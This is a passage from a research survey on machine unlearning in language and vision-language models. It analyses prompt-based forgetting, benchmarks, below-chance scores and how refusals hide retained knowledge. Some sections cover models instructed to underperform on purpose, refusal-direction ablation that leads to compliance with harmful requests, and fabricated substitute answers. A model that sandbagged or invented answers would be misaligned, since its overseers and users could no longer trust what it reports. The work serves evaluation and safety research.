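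Across the 12 methods, selectivity in behaviour and selectivity in the weights were essentially uncorrelated ($r = -0.13$). With so few points, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.65 to +0.48, so the two may still be related, but the result does show that one is a poor substitute for the other. The labels also depend on the combination of method, model and benchmark. RMU, for example, was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

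TRIAGE doesn't measure whether knowledge is present. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that a shift in sensitivity may reflect removal, suppression or rerouting of the same knowledge. On TOFU the shifts were close to zero for most methods, which they find ambiguous. Facts learned in a brief fine-tuning may need only a slight change to undo, so a barely altered network might have lost them completely or not at all. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend checking the model's answers to find out which.

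## When a model is told to forget: compliance and erasure

When a developer only tells a model to forget, the weights stay frozen, so any change in the answers comes from the prompt. An instruction can therefore produce at most compliance, which can be thorough or patchy. Some tests cannot distinguish this compliance from real ignorance.

### From changed labels to lists of forbidden concepts

*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes a method meant to remove the effect of single training records from models that are accessible only through an interface. Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a model to rate customers, and Alice, whose record was labelled "positive", asks for deletion. Before every new question, the bank adds Alice's record to the prompt with a randomly changed label, such as "neutral", along with several other records that have their correct labels.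 The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about Alice, and the correct ones keep it from overcorrecting.

They applied the retraining definition to the model's outputs. They trained ten models on different samples of the data, so that any given record was used to train some models but not others. They then tested whether the prompted model's confidence on the deleted records revealed that it had been trained on them. On this test the prompts did about as well as methods that change the weights, and sometimes better. But the method has an odd drawback for privacy, because the bank must keep Alice's record to put it into the prompt.

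Some later work also used prompts but did not compare the result with a retrained model. *Visual In-Context Learning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) showed a VLM example pictures with deliberately wrong labels, then measured "unlearning accuracy", the share of new pictures of the same kind to which the model gave the wrong label. A model can score well by copying a label from the prompt, even if it still recognises the picture.

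*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested plain instructions by telling five models to answer as if they had never known the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 graded the answers for familiarity with the books on a scale from 0 to 5, and the instruction halved Llama-2-7B's score. More capable models did better, and GPT-4 itself did best, partly because it refused to answer. On questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, however, a one-line instruction did not change the model's response at all.

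They also told a model to answer incorrectly whenever a question could help someone build a weapon. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7% to 48.7%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, fell almost as much, from 58.1% to 46.1%. RMU, which changes the weights, lowered biology accuracy to 31.2% but MMLU accuracy only to 57.1%.

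Thaker and colleagues argued that outputs are what matter if users can reach a model only through an interface, and that unlearning comes too late anyway if the old weights are already public. They did not claim that a prompt erases anything, and their argument assumes that users ask ordinary questions and do not try to trick the model. They also called for metrics that can separate prompting from fine-tuning, because most benchmarks looked only at outputs. In 2026, Gupta and colleagues found near-zero Forget Quality for prompt-based methods with large forget sets. Much of that result comes from the number of questions, so it is weaker evidence of such a separation than it appears to be.

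### Forgetting everything after a date

A language model that has read about an election cannot fairly be tested on predicting it, so people who test models as forecasters instruct them to answer as if their knowledge ended earlier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested two such instructions on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. The instructions worked on about 82.5% of direct factual questions, such as who was president of the United States on a given date, and on about 70% of questions about words whose meaning had changed, but on only 19.2% of questions that a later event affects indirectly. For example, a model whose knowledge ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic, which the question never mentions.

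Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% and 70.1% of them under the two instructions, against 15.2% and 12.5% for DeepSeek-V3. A reasoning model can probably infer that the Games moved because of the pandemic, that the pandemic came after the cutoff, and that it should therefore ignore both. This inference uses the forbidden knowledge, so a higher "unlearn success rate" may reflect better access to what the model is supposed to have forgotten.

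*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reduces leakage with recall-based prompting, which relies on the model's own knowledge, and warns that the method "cannot guarantee true forgetting". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) uses a stricter test, comparing how models perform when told to ignore what they know with how they perform when they really don't know. It tests nine models on 470 resolved yes-or-no forecasting questions, some resolved before a model's training data ended and others afterwards. If the instruction worked, a model should do equally well on both groups. The models did not, although the comparison depends on the two groups of questions being equally hard.

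### A benchmark for forbidden pictures

VLM-UnBench, which Tan and colleagues released in April 2026, applies the same idea to images. They use their behaviourist definition to test 13 configurations of open-weight VLMs on pictures from seven datasets. The concepts to forget fall into four levels: objects such as dogs, scenes such as airport terminals, attributes such as colours, and private or protected identities such as celebrities and brand logos. Each question usually has four options. Where a dataset groups its concepts, two of the wrong options come from the same group as the right one and the third comes from outside it. For a photograph of a dog, the wrong options might be "cat", "horse" and "aeroplane".

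The benchmark has three probes. P1 asks directly what the picture shows. P2, the negation probe, falsely states that the object is not a dog and asks for the most likely of the remaining options. P3, the confirmation probe, states that the object is a dog and forbids the correct option.

Tan and colleagues turn these into five conditions. At baseline, the model gets the direct question and no instruction. The soft instruction adds a list of forbidden concepts and tells the model to choose a different option if the answer involves any of them. The medium instruction states that the listed classes "have been unlearned" and that the model must not select them. The other two conditions use P2 and P3, and Tan and colleagues call them oracle conditions because the prompt names the target for each picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, from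 the appendix.

| Forbidden concepts | Baseline | Soft instruction | Target named and forbidden (P3) | Negation (P2) | Retained items, baseline → soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects (COCO) | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 98.8 → 99.4 |
| 5 aerial scenes (AID) | 80.0 | 59.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 84.7 → 86.3 |
| 5 celebrities | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.7 | 62.7 | 98.0 → 98.5 |
| 3 colours (LAD-Color) | 48.0 | 24.3 | 31.3 | 49.0 | 46.8 → 61.2 |
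| 3 habitats (LAD-Habitat) | 55.3 | 14.7 | 34.0 | 46.7 | 36.0 → 39.0 |
| 3 spatial relations (SpatialMQA) | 30.0 | 10.7 | 23.3 | 24.7 | 34.7 → 55.0 |

On COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, the soft instruction, which listed forbidden objects, had almost no effect. The same model was able to avoid correct answers, since it did so every time the prompt named the correct option.

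Tan and colleagues conclude that realistic prompts produced no genuine forgetting, but the weights were frozen, so no result could have shown otherwise. The experiment does measure how far VLMs comply with instructions to forget. The summary reports that forget accuracy stays near baseline under the soft and medium instructions and drops sharply when the instruction names the target, but the results in the appendix are less clear-cut.

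For this model, the soft instruction halved accuracy on colours and cut it by almost three quarters on habitats. In both cases it lowered accuracy more than naming the target did, even though Tan and colleagues treat naming the target as the upper bound on compliance. The wording may partly explain this, because the template for objects produces sentences such as "The object in the image is black" when the target is a colour. The large drops also come mostly from settings where the model was already unsure of the picture and the list had three concepts instead of ten. The data do not separate these two explanations.

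Naming the target had less effect than the summary suggests. Six of the ten models tested on COCO, excluding the "Thinking" variants, still scored above 97% when the prompt named the object and forbade it. Tan and colleagues describe Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct as similar to but slightly weaker than the 8-billion-parameter version. But in their appendix, the smaller model scored 100% on COCO and 96.7% on indoor scenes in this condition, while the larger model scored zero on both.

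The last column of the table helps explain what the soft instruction does when it works. Accuracy on retained colours rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, and on retained spatial relations from 34.7% to 55.0%. The forbidden concepts can appear as wrong options in the questions about retained ones, and a model that rules them out has fewer options left. With two of four options gone, blind guessing scores 50%. The instruction therefore works as a hint on the retained questions, though it should not make the model better at recognising the retained concepts. On the forget set, the right answer is always a forbidden concept, so ruling out those concepts removes it.

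The baseline and the negation probe, at 48.0% and 49.0%, rule out successful forgetting as the explanation for the 24.3% on forbidden colours, even though that score is almost exactly at chance. The model could easily be obeying on many questions and answering others as it did before.

### Why a score below chance points to information

If a model gets none of 40 four-choice questions right, guessing is a poor explanation:

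$$\Pr(\text{0 correct in 40}) = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{40} \approx 0.00001.$$

Guessing would produce even five or fewer correct answers only about 4% of the time. The COCO scores in the appendix are multiples of 1/800, so the zero there probably means no correct answers in 800 questions. The probability of that result from guessing is about $10^{-100}$.

To miss the right option every time, a model needs something that distinguishes that option from the others. Its answers therefore give an observer information about the right option. On a question with four options, each answer rules out one, which provides $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.42$ bits. With only two options, the answer reveals the right option. For example, if a model told to forget a concept always answers "sheep" when the choice is dog or sheep, and "horse" when it is dog or horse, an observer can infer that it is avoiding "dog".

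Clinicians use the same reasoning to detect people who feign memory loss. Suppose a patient looks at 50 pictures, then sees 50 pairs and has to say which picture in each pair was in the original set. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right, and would get 17 or fewer right less than 2% of the time. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Below-Chance Blindness* that scoring well below chance on these symptom validity tests takes more knowledge than scoring at chance. Such a low score is strong evidence of feigning, but few people who feign a deficit score that low. Because a score at chance doesn't rule out feigning, clinicians combine several tests and cut-off scores.

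Cacioli tried the test on three small language models, telling them to underperform deliberately on exam questions with ten options, where chance is 10%. Accuracy did not fall significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly gave the same answers as before. Llama-3-8B changed many of its answers by favouring the middle of the list, choosing option E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points when he told it to do badly. A model can therefore suppress much of its knowledge without scoring below chance, so a score near chance is weak evidence of forgetting. Cacioli suggests checking whether the answers cluster on certain positions, which would have detected Llama's underperformance.

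A different instruction did push two of the three models below chance. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy on economics fell from 54.6% to 2.4%. The prompt did not name an answer, so the model had to work out from the question which option to avoid.

Qwen could pick the right answer in economics only about half the time, but avoided it in almost 98% of cases. Avoiding the right answer takes less knowledge than finding it, because the model only needs to recognise one clearly wrong option. A VLM that could tell only that a spaniel is not an aeroplane would also score zero if asked for the least likely label. A score far below chance is therefore evidence that the model has some relevant information, but it doesn't prove that the model could identify the dog as a spaniel.

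Models can also score below chance for reasons unrelated to avoidance. When Thaker and colleagues put their Harry Potter instruction before questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing which of four endings best completes a short text, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B fell from 57.7% to 18.9%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, although nobody had told the model to avoid the right ending. HellaSwag's wrong endings are designed to mislead language models, which may be enough to explain the low score. In VLM-UnBench, InternVL3-8B scored 19.0% on retained aerial scenes at baseline, a result that guessing would produce about 1% of the time. Tan and colleagues record an answer as invalid if it contains no digit from 0 to 3, so a model could score below chance just by replying in words. An auditor should therefore count invalid answers separately and run the same questions without the instruction.

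### When the prompt gives the answer away

The argument from low scores has a more serious problem in VLM-UnBench. In the condition where Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored zero, the prompt told it which option to avoid. It could match the word "dog" in the instruction to one of the options and choose another without using the picture. The zero shows that the model had some way to identify the right answer, but the prompt is enough to explain that. The evidence that the model recognises dogs is its 100% score at baseline.

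The spatial questions suggest that models use this shortcut. At baseline, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct got 30.0% of the forget set right, so it could hardly recognise the relations it was supposed to forget. Under the soft instruction, its score fell to 10.7%. It probably avoided the words on the list, which always included the right answer, rather than recognising the relations and avoiding them.

A control with blank or unrelated pictures would help show whether the model avoids a word because of what it sees, but Tan and colleagues report none. The P3 prompt forbids the correct option only if the model sees the target, so a model that uses the picture has no reason to avoid "dog" when the image is a grey square. If the model avoids "dog" as often with the grey square as with the spaniel, its low score doesn't show whether it recognises the dog. If it avoids the word only when a dog is present,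 it must be getting that information from the picture.

Four idealised models illustrate what the conditions can distinguish. The percentages are the expected forget accuracy on four-choice questions about dogs, assuming "obeys" means never choosing an option that the prompt rules out.

| Model | Baseline | Soft instruction | Target named (P3) | Negation (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises dogs and obeys | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
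| Recognises dogs and ignores the instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cannot recognise dogs but obeys | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cannot recognise dogs and ignores the instruction | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Among models that obey the added text, only the baseline distinguishes those that recognise dogs from those that do not. The three conditions with added text give identical results for both groups because the text alone determines which option to avoid, so these conditions measure obedience. If a model ignores the text, its results in these conditions match the baseline.

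Tan and colleagues are inconsistent about how a model that has forgotten a concept should respond to the negation probe. When they introduce the probe, they write that a genuinely forgetful model should handle it naturally, while a model that merely suppresses its output may behave anomalously. In their evaluation protocol, however, they count a result as evidence of genuine forgetting only if the model does badly under the soft instruction and behaves anomalously under the oracle probes, which include negation. The same behaviour would therefore count against forgetting in one passage and for it in the other. They also do not define what would be anomalous.

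It is also hard to count a high score on the negation probe as a failure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still chose the right object on COCO 97.1% of the time after the prompt had falsely denied that it was there. In most applications, users would want the model to rely on the image instead of the false prompt.

The experiment also doesn't fully test forgetting under the behaviourist definition. Each run adds only one piece of text to the question, so the oracle prompts replace the soft instruction instead of testing it. No model in the study was told to forget dogs and then asked a negated or otherwise indirect question about them. This hardly matters for COCO, because the answers to the direct question already refute any claim of forgetting. It matters for colours and habitats, where the soft instruction did lower the score and an indirect question might have recovered the knowledge.

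### When disclosure helps, and when everything fails

Some models became more accurate when the prompt named the target and forbade it. On aerial scenes, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 93.2% for SmolVLM2 (2.2 billion parameters) and from 66.0% to 83.6% for InternVL3-1B. On celebrities, it rose from 70.0% to 89.3% for Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct. Naming the target supplies the right answer, and these models appear to have used it without following the prohibition. Their scores reflect how small models handle a prohibition more than what they can recognise in an image.

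The three Thinking variants of Qwen3-VL, which reason before they answer, have the opposite problem. On COCO, the 8-billion-parameter variant's forget accuracy under the soft instruction was 30.9%, one of the best results in the study by that measure, but it was already 30.4% at baseline. The variant also scored only 25.8% on objects it had not been asked to forget, compared with 98.8% for its Instruct counterpart. Tan and colleagues rightly attribute such scores to weak task performance, not unlearning.

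The scoring may be part of the cause. The benchmark takes the first standalone digit from 0 to 3 in the output as the answer. If a model writes out its reasoning and begins by discussing option 0, or mentions that there are 2 animals on the lawn, the program may record that digit instead of the model's final answer. This would produce scores near chance however well the model recognised the picture. Readers cannot tell from the published accuracies alone how often this happened, but misread answers are a more likely explanation than a VLM of this size being unable to recognise common objects.

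An instruction can change a model's score substantially without affecting forgetting. InternVL3-8B's accuracy on forbidden aerial scenes rose from 26.0% at baseline to 54.8% when the soft instruction told it not to reveal them. Its retain accuracy also rose, from 19.0% to 46.7%. Perhaps the extra text led it to answer in the expected format more often. An average over models combines these rises with real drops in accuracy from compliance, so it can stay close to the baseline even when individual models' scores change a lot.

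### Image generators do not even comply

A VLM processes the instruction with a language model trained to follow instructions, but many image generators have only a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors that guide the picture. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told such generators to forget everything about a target, such as Vincent van Gogh, and then to make a picture of it. The generators still produced both van Gogh's recognisable face and his style of brushwork.

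To find out why, they examined CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.5. They compared the vector for each full prompt with the vector for a simple description such as "a photo of a panda", using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the instruction worked at this stage, it should push the two vectors apart. Across ten concepts, it lowered their similarity by only 0.045 on average. A control prompt that merely restated the concept had about the same similarity to the simple description, so most of the drop probably came from the longer wording.

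Zhang and colleagues then deleted parts of the prompt. Removing the words for the concept lowered the similarity by 0.241 on average, while removing the words of the instruction, such as "forget" and "anything", raised it slightly, by 0.027 on average. The encoder's output depends heavily on the concept the prompt mentions and hardly at all on the request to leave it out. This may be because CLIP learned from captions, which seldom describe what a picture does not contain.

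The finished images changed even less. With eight images for each concept and type of prompt, the instruction lowered the similarity between image and concept by an average of 0.0006. Similarity fell for only six of the ten concepts, which is consistent with chance.

They also tracked cross-attention, the mechanism by which each region of the emerging picture draws on the words of the prompt. For a set of words $\mathcal{I}$ they took the average share of attention over all $S$ steps of generation,

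$$\mathrm{AUC}(\mathcal{I}) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} m_{\mathcal{I}}(s),$$

where $m_{\mathcal{I}}(s)$ is the share those words receive at step $s$. The words of the instruction did get a noticeable share. But the share of the concept's own words fell by only about 0.004 on average. Even that small fall may not reflect the meaning of "forget", since the shares add up to one and any additional words would take some attention away from the rest.

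The main prompt in this study is somewhat unfair because it tells the model to forget a concept and also asks for a picture of it, so a generator that draws van Gogh is following at least half of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a consistent request, for an image that does not rely on any information, style or attributes associated with van Gogh, and a similar one for Mickey Mouse. The SD-XL generator still tended to produce the forbidden subject. Zhang and colleagues present these results as examples, without rates, and they tested few concepts and only generators with CLIP-style encoders. Generators that process prompts in a fundamentally different way might follow such requests better.

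## Refusals, wrong answers and nonsense in place of the forgotten answer

Developers can also train a model to avoid a target, so that the prompt needs no instruction. The training objective largely determines what the model produces instead. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) argue in *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* that models give degenerate or hallucinated responses, or refuse excessively, because most methods never specify a replacement.

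Kim and colleagues made two 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6 forget 5, 10 or 20 celebrities, then showed the models photographs and asked for specific information about the person in each one. The table gives sample answers for Rihanna, with average scores for ten forgotten celebrities on the Mistral version. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Training objective | Answer to a photograph of Rihanna | Informative | Hallucinated |
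|---|---|---|---|
| None | Her name and career | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Gradient ascent | The word "known", over and over | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NPO | Nothing | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Training on random answers | A biography of Donald Trump | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Training on refusals | "I'm not the best source for that information." | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All four methods had a perfect Unlearning Success Rate. This metric compares the words of an answer with the Wikipedia summaries of the right person and of other people. An answer counts as a success if at least one other person's summary matches it as well as the right person's does, or better. A blank answer counts as a success because it scores zero against every summary.

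### Nonsense

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the old answer without specifying a replacement, so the lost probability can shift to any other output. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked at the first token that models produced after such training on WMDP's biology questions. The probability had become concentrated on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones.

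Nonsense counts as forgetting when measured by word overlap or accuracy. But a model has to generate coherent text to answer an open question, so nonsense may only mean that it has lost this general ability. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, NPO also reduced the informativeness of answers about celebrities the model was supposed to remember, from 3.87 to 1.60. The model's failure to answer questions about Rihanna is therefore weak evidence that it forgot her in particular.

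This kind of damage can look like an honest admission of ignorance. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to multiple-choice questions, and models trained with gradient-ascent methods chose it often. When the researchers replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, the models chose that sentence at a similarly high rate. The models had mostly learned to prefer the last position. When the researchers shuffled the position of the fifth option, NPO models chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

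### Fluent wrong answers

Training on randomly chosen answers teaches a model to give fluent but unrelated answers. RMU can have a similar effect without any replacement text, because it scrambles the internal representation and the later layers still produce an answer. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that, after RMU, invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of severe cardiovascular risks.

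A wrong answer lowers accuracy, so standard metrics count it as successful forgetting. It shows that another answer is now more probable under that prompt, but the true answer could be almost as probable. A consistent substitute can also preserve the information in another form. If a model says "rabbit" for every dog and for nothing else, it still separates dogs from all other animals, and anyone who knows the substitution can undo it. But a model that had forgotten would also give wrong answers, so a wrong answer isn't evidence against forgetting.

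### Refusals and "I don't know"

Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline forget-set questions or answer "I don't know". Gu and colleagues found that one such method made the model refuse many open questions, but it still picked the right answers with high accuracy when the same questions were multiple-choice.

They also asked each refused question a second time. After RMU and then "I don't know" training, a model refused 63.4% of questions the first time, but only 26.2% both times. This shows that the refusal was unstable, but not that the knowledge survived, because a model that stops refusing may invent an answer. Their own method, ReVa, trains the activations for forget-set questions towards an internal state associated with refusal, and the resulting model refused 45.4% of questions both times. Consistent refusal is useful to users, but a model could learn it while keeping all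 its knowledge.

*Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* trains extra modules that alter the visual features before they reach the language model. It scales their effect by how closely the input resembles a forgotten category, and at a scale of zero the original features pass through unchanged. This design leaves the original knowledge in place. The main metric for forgetting is the share of responses that refuse in terms suited to the category, which can show that the refusals are well aimed but indicates little about what the model still knows.

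Refusals also spread to questions the model should answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, after refusal training, the informativeness of answers about celebrities the model was supposed to remember fell from 3.87 to 1.00, the lowest possible score. After repeated deletion requests, models may also answer a question about one category with the refusal meant for another.

### What would an ignorant model say?

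Kim and colleagues studied how a VLM responds to photographs of people it doesn't recognise. Before any unlearning, they sorted its answers by whether they named the person. Answers without the name contained 2.72 colour words and 0.05 proper nouns on average, compared with 0.68 and 4.04 in answers with the name. Some of the difference in proper nouns follows from the sorting, since a name is a proper noun, but the difference in colour words suggests that the model also changes the subject, describing hair, clothes and background when it doesn't know who someone is.

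Their method, PUBG, trains the model to do the same for forgotten people. They told the original model to imagine seeing the person for the first time, used its descriptions as training targets, and added gradient ascent on the personal facts. The resulting model scored 3.4 for informativeness. The original model, given only that instruction, scored 4.6 and also had a perfect Unlearning Success Rate. Its weights had not changed, so a model can do well on these measures by imitating ignorance, without having forgotten anything.

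A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a text question does not necessarily refuse to answer it. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the unlearning method RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology, but the model refused only 1.4% of the open questions, about the same as before unlearning, and usually gave some answer. A high refusal rate after unlearning is therefore more likely to come from training the model to refuse than from the loss of knowledge alone.

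A refusal aimed only at the target can also show that the model still recognises it. Suppose a VLM describes every stranger's clothes but declines to discuss one man. It must be distinguishing his face from theirs, which a model that had never seen him could not do. An observer can also infer from the refusal that someone probably wanted him removed. Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, warn that unnatural answers may expose an unlearning operation, and argue that an unlearned model should respond like one that never learned the fact.

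Nonsense answers can also reveal what a model was made to forget. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) compares a 34-billion-parameter model before and after RMU. After RMU, the model's answers on hazardous subjects became incoherent while its answers to ordinary exam questions remained fluent, and this contrast points to the forgotten subject. Chen, Pal and colleagues also trained classifiers that could recognise unlearned models with over 90% accuracy, even from answers to unrelated questions. The classifiers were trained on examples from both the original and the unlearned model, which an outsider may not have.

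People the model has never seen would make a useful control for refusals. If the model declines to identify a forgotten person in exactly the same way as it declines to identify a stranger, the refusal no longer distinguishes the two. Guang and colleagues build this comparison into their training. They measure the activations produced by synthetic faces paired with private questions, and train the model so that photographs of forgotten people produce similar activations.

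There is still a strong case for refusal. When a user asks about a medicine, "I don't know" is much safer than an invented description. If the question is about a person the model was made to forget to protect his privacy, an invented answer might defame him by attributing someone else's criminal conviction to him. Gu and colleagues argue that fabricated substitutes mislead users more than stated uncertainty does, and count them as dishonest even when the original fact is gone from the model.

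This can conflict with the retraining definition, since a model never trained on the fact might give a confident wrong answer, and matching its behaviour would mean reproducing that mistake. A developer can reasonably prefer the refusal, but should test separately for information the model still retains. Describing the picture avoids part of the conflict, because the description can be truthful and natural. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this solution may not extend to open-ended text questions, which have no picture to describe.

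### Why a network can refuse what it knows

A model could refuse because it has no answer, but it can also compute an answer and decline to give it. The influential paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction in activation space that largely determined whether chat models refused. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones. Since one direction affected refusals on many subjects, refusal did not seem to depend on whether the model had the relevant knowledge.

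*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two findings from 2025 that show a more complicated structure. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including those of harmful requests, tasks beyond the model's abilities and incomplete questions. Their directions clearly differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them raised refusal rates in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Refusals of impossible or unclear requests also relied partly on components that safety refusals did not need.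 A trained "I don't know" may therefore work somewhat differently from a safety refusal.

Models' behaviour shows the same separation between knowledge and refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave WMDP questions in open and multiple-choice form to ordinary chat models that had not undergone unlearning. The models answered the multiple-choice versions of questions they had refused about as accurately as those of questions they had never refused. The internal evidence was much weaker for Qwen3-8B than for Llama-3.1-8B, but the answers alone show that refusal on an open question is little indication of whether a model knows the answer.

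### Training forgetting and refusal separately

If a model can refuse without forgetting and forget without refusing, a developer who wants both forgetting and honest refusals has to train for both. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, do so with a method called Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD). They want "honest ignorance", in which the model has lost the answer, admits that it lacks the information, and still answers everything else.

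The knowledge channel applies NPO's loss only to the tokens of the answer, such as "Jasper Norwood" in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". Because the loss uses the correct text instead of the model's own response, it keeps working after the model has learned to refuse.

The behaviour channel teaches the refusal. The model generates eight answers to each forget-set question. A frozen copy of the original model, told that it has no information about the person, supplies next-token probabilities at each step, and training moves the model's probabilities towards them. If an answer already contains "Jasper", however, the frozen copy tends to complete the name. Chen, Wen and colleagues therefore set the probability of a blocked set $\mathcal{B}$ of target tokens to zero and rescale the rest:

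$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \notin \mathcal{B}]}{\sum_{u \notin \mathcal{B}} p(u)}.$$

A retain channel uses the same frozen copy, this time with the correct answer in its prompt, to train the model to keep answering questions about other people.

They tested FASD on MLLMU-Bench, whose forget set consists of fictitious people with faces and biographies. All models first learned these profiles through fine-tuning. In the forced-choice test, the model had to give one of four letters, so it could not lower its score by refusing. These are the percentages for Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 forget-set questions:

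| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Exact "I don't know" | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.7 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| Told to say "I don't know" | 0.0 | 100.0 | 43.3 |
| Activations steered towards refusal | 0.0 | 92.5 | 45.8 |
| FASD | 5.0 | 70.0 | 15.8 |

The instruction and the steering both brought ordinary accuracy to zero, but a forced-choice test still recovered many of the answers. Even so, a low forced-choice score doesn't establish that the information is gone, because the instructed model scored 43.3% and the original scored 64.2%, although they have the same weights. If the models guess whenever they don't know the answer, those scores correspond to knowing about 24% and 52% of the answers.

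FASD's score of 15.8% raises the opposite concern, that the model is avoiding the right answer. Guessing would produce a score this low only about 1% of the time. Chen, Wen and colleagues do not count such avoidance as forgetting, so they ranked the four options by the probability the model gave each one. The right answer came first in 15.8% of cases, second in 30.0%, third in 30.0% and last in 24.2%. An attacker who always picked the option at the same rank would therefore be right at most 30% of the time, which is not significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

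They then rotated the options so that each one appeared once under every letter. Average accuracy was 27.7%, down from 56.0% before unlearning, so the low score in the original order probably mostly reflected a preference for certain letters. A further correction for this preference gave 30.0%. With only 120 questions, that result is compatible with a model that retains none of the answers, but also with one that retains nearly a fifth of them.

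The adversarial checks added irrelevant text, reworded the questions, told the model not to refuse, or began the answer for it. Accuracy stayed between 1.7% and 3.9%, whereas guessing would score about 25%. Chen, Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that no intact knowledge was left to recover, but scores so far below chance suggest that the model usually kept refusing or gave no valid option. The checks therefore measured how persistent the refusal was more than what the model knew.

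Without the knowledge channel, the model still refused well, but its forced-choice accuracy was 50.0%, which supports the claim that refusal can hide knowledge. Without the behaviour channel, accuracy was even higher, at 58.3%, only slightly below the original 64.2%. The knowledge channel therefore did little by itself to remove knowledge, and accuracy fell sharply only when both channels were present. Forgetfulness, a metric that scores answers from 0 to 5 for not disclosing the target, was about 4.9 in all three cases.

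Chen, Wen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the probes they used, finding no evidence that the knowledge "remains concealed or recoverable under these conditions". Their main results include a harder condition with reworded questions and transformed images of the forgotten people. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still got 40.0% right in this condition, down from 60.8%. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 35.8%, down from 41.7%, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 49.2% to 7.5%. Rewording alone had not helped the larger Qwen model in the adversarial checks, so the changed images may have made the difference.

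## Images, names and relations: several routes to one concept

Changing the images in the FASD test could matter because pictures and words enter a VLM through different components. Unlearning can block one route to a fact and leave another open.

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder divides a picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, often a small network, converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the question and writes the answer. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) compare LLaVA-1.5, which works this way, with InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. In InstructBLIP, a module called a Q-Former condenses the picture into a fixed number of vectors. IDEFICS has extra layers that let the language model use information from the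 picture while it processes the text.

Suppose a VLM has learned about Anna Schmidt, a fictitious person. If a user names her and asks for her date of birth, the question goes straight to the language model. If the user shows her photograph, the encoder and projector have to pass on enough detail for the language model to connect the face with the facts it learned about her. A user can also identify her by a description, such as her address, or by a relation, such as being Maria Rodriguez's friend.

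"Forgotten" can therefore mean several things. If the encoder no longer distinguishes Anna's face from other faces, the model fails questions about her photograph but still gives her date of birth when prompted with her name. If the model recognises her face but no longer produces her name, it may still give her date of birth when shown the photograph. If the language model has lost her date of birth, it may still name her from the photograph.

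### Forgetting a person

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* tests these routes with 60 synthetic people. Each has 25 attributes, such as an ID number and a medication, and about 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and documents. The researchers taught six VLMs the profiles through direct questions and answers, then tried to make them forget one or five of the people. For each person they asked 81 test questions of four types:

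- **Attribute access (AA, 42 questions)** asks for a fact about someone identified by name, face or fingerprint.
- **Identity access (IA, 22 questions)** asks whom a fact, document or image belongs to. Half of these questions use indirect evidence, such as a document with the name masked.
- **Identity binding (IB, 8 questions)** presents two observations, such as two photographs of the same face, and asks whether they belong to the same person.
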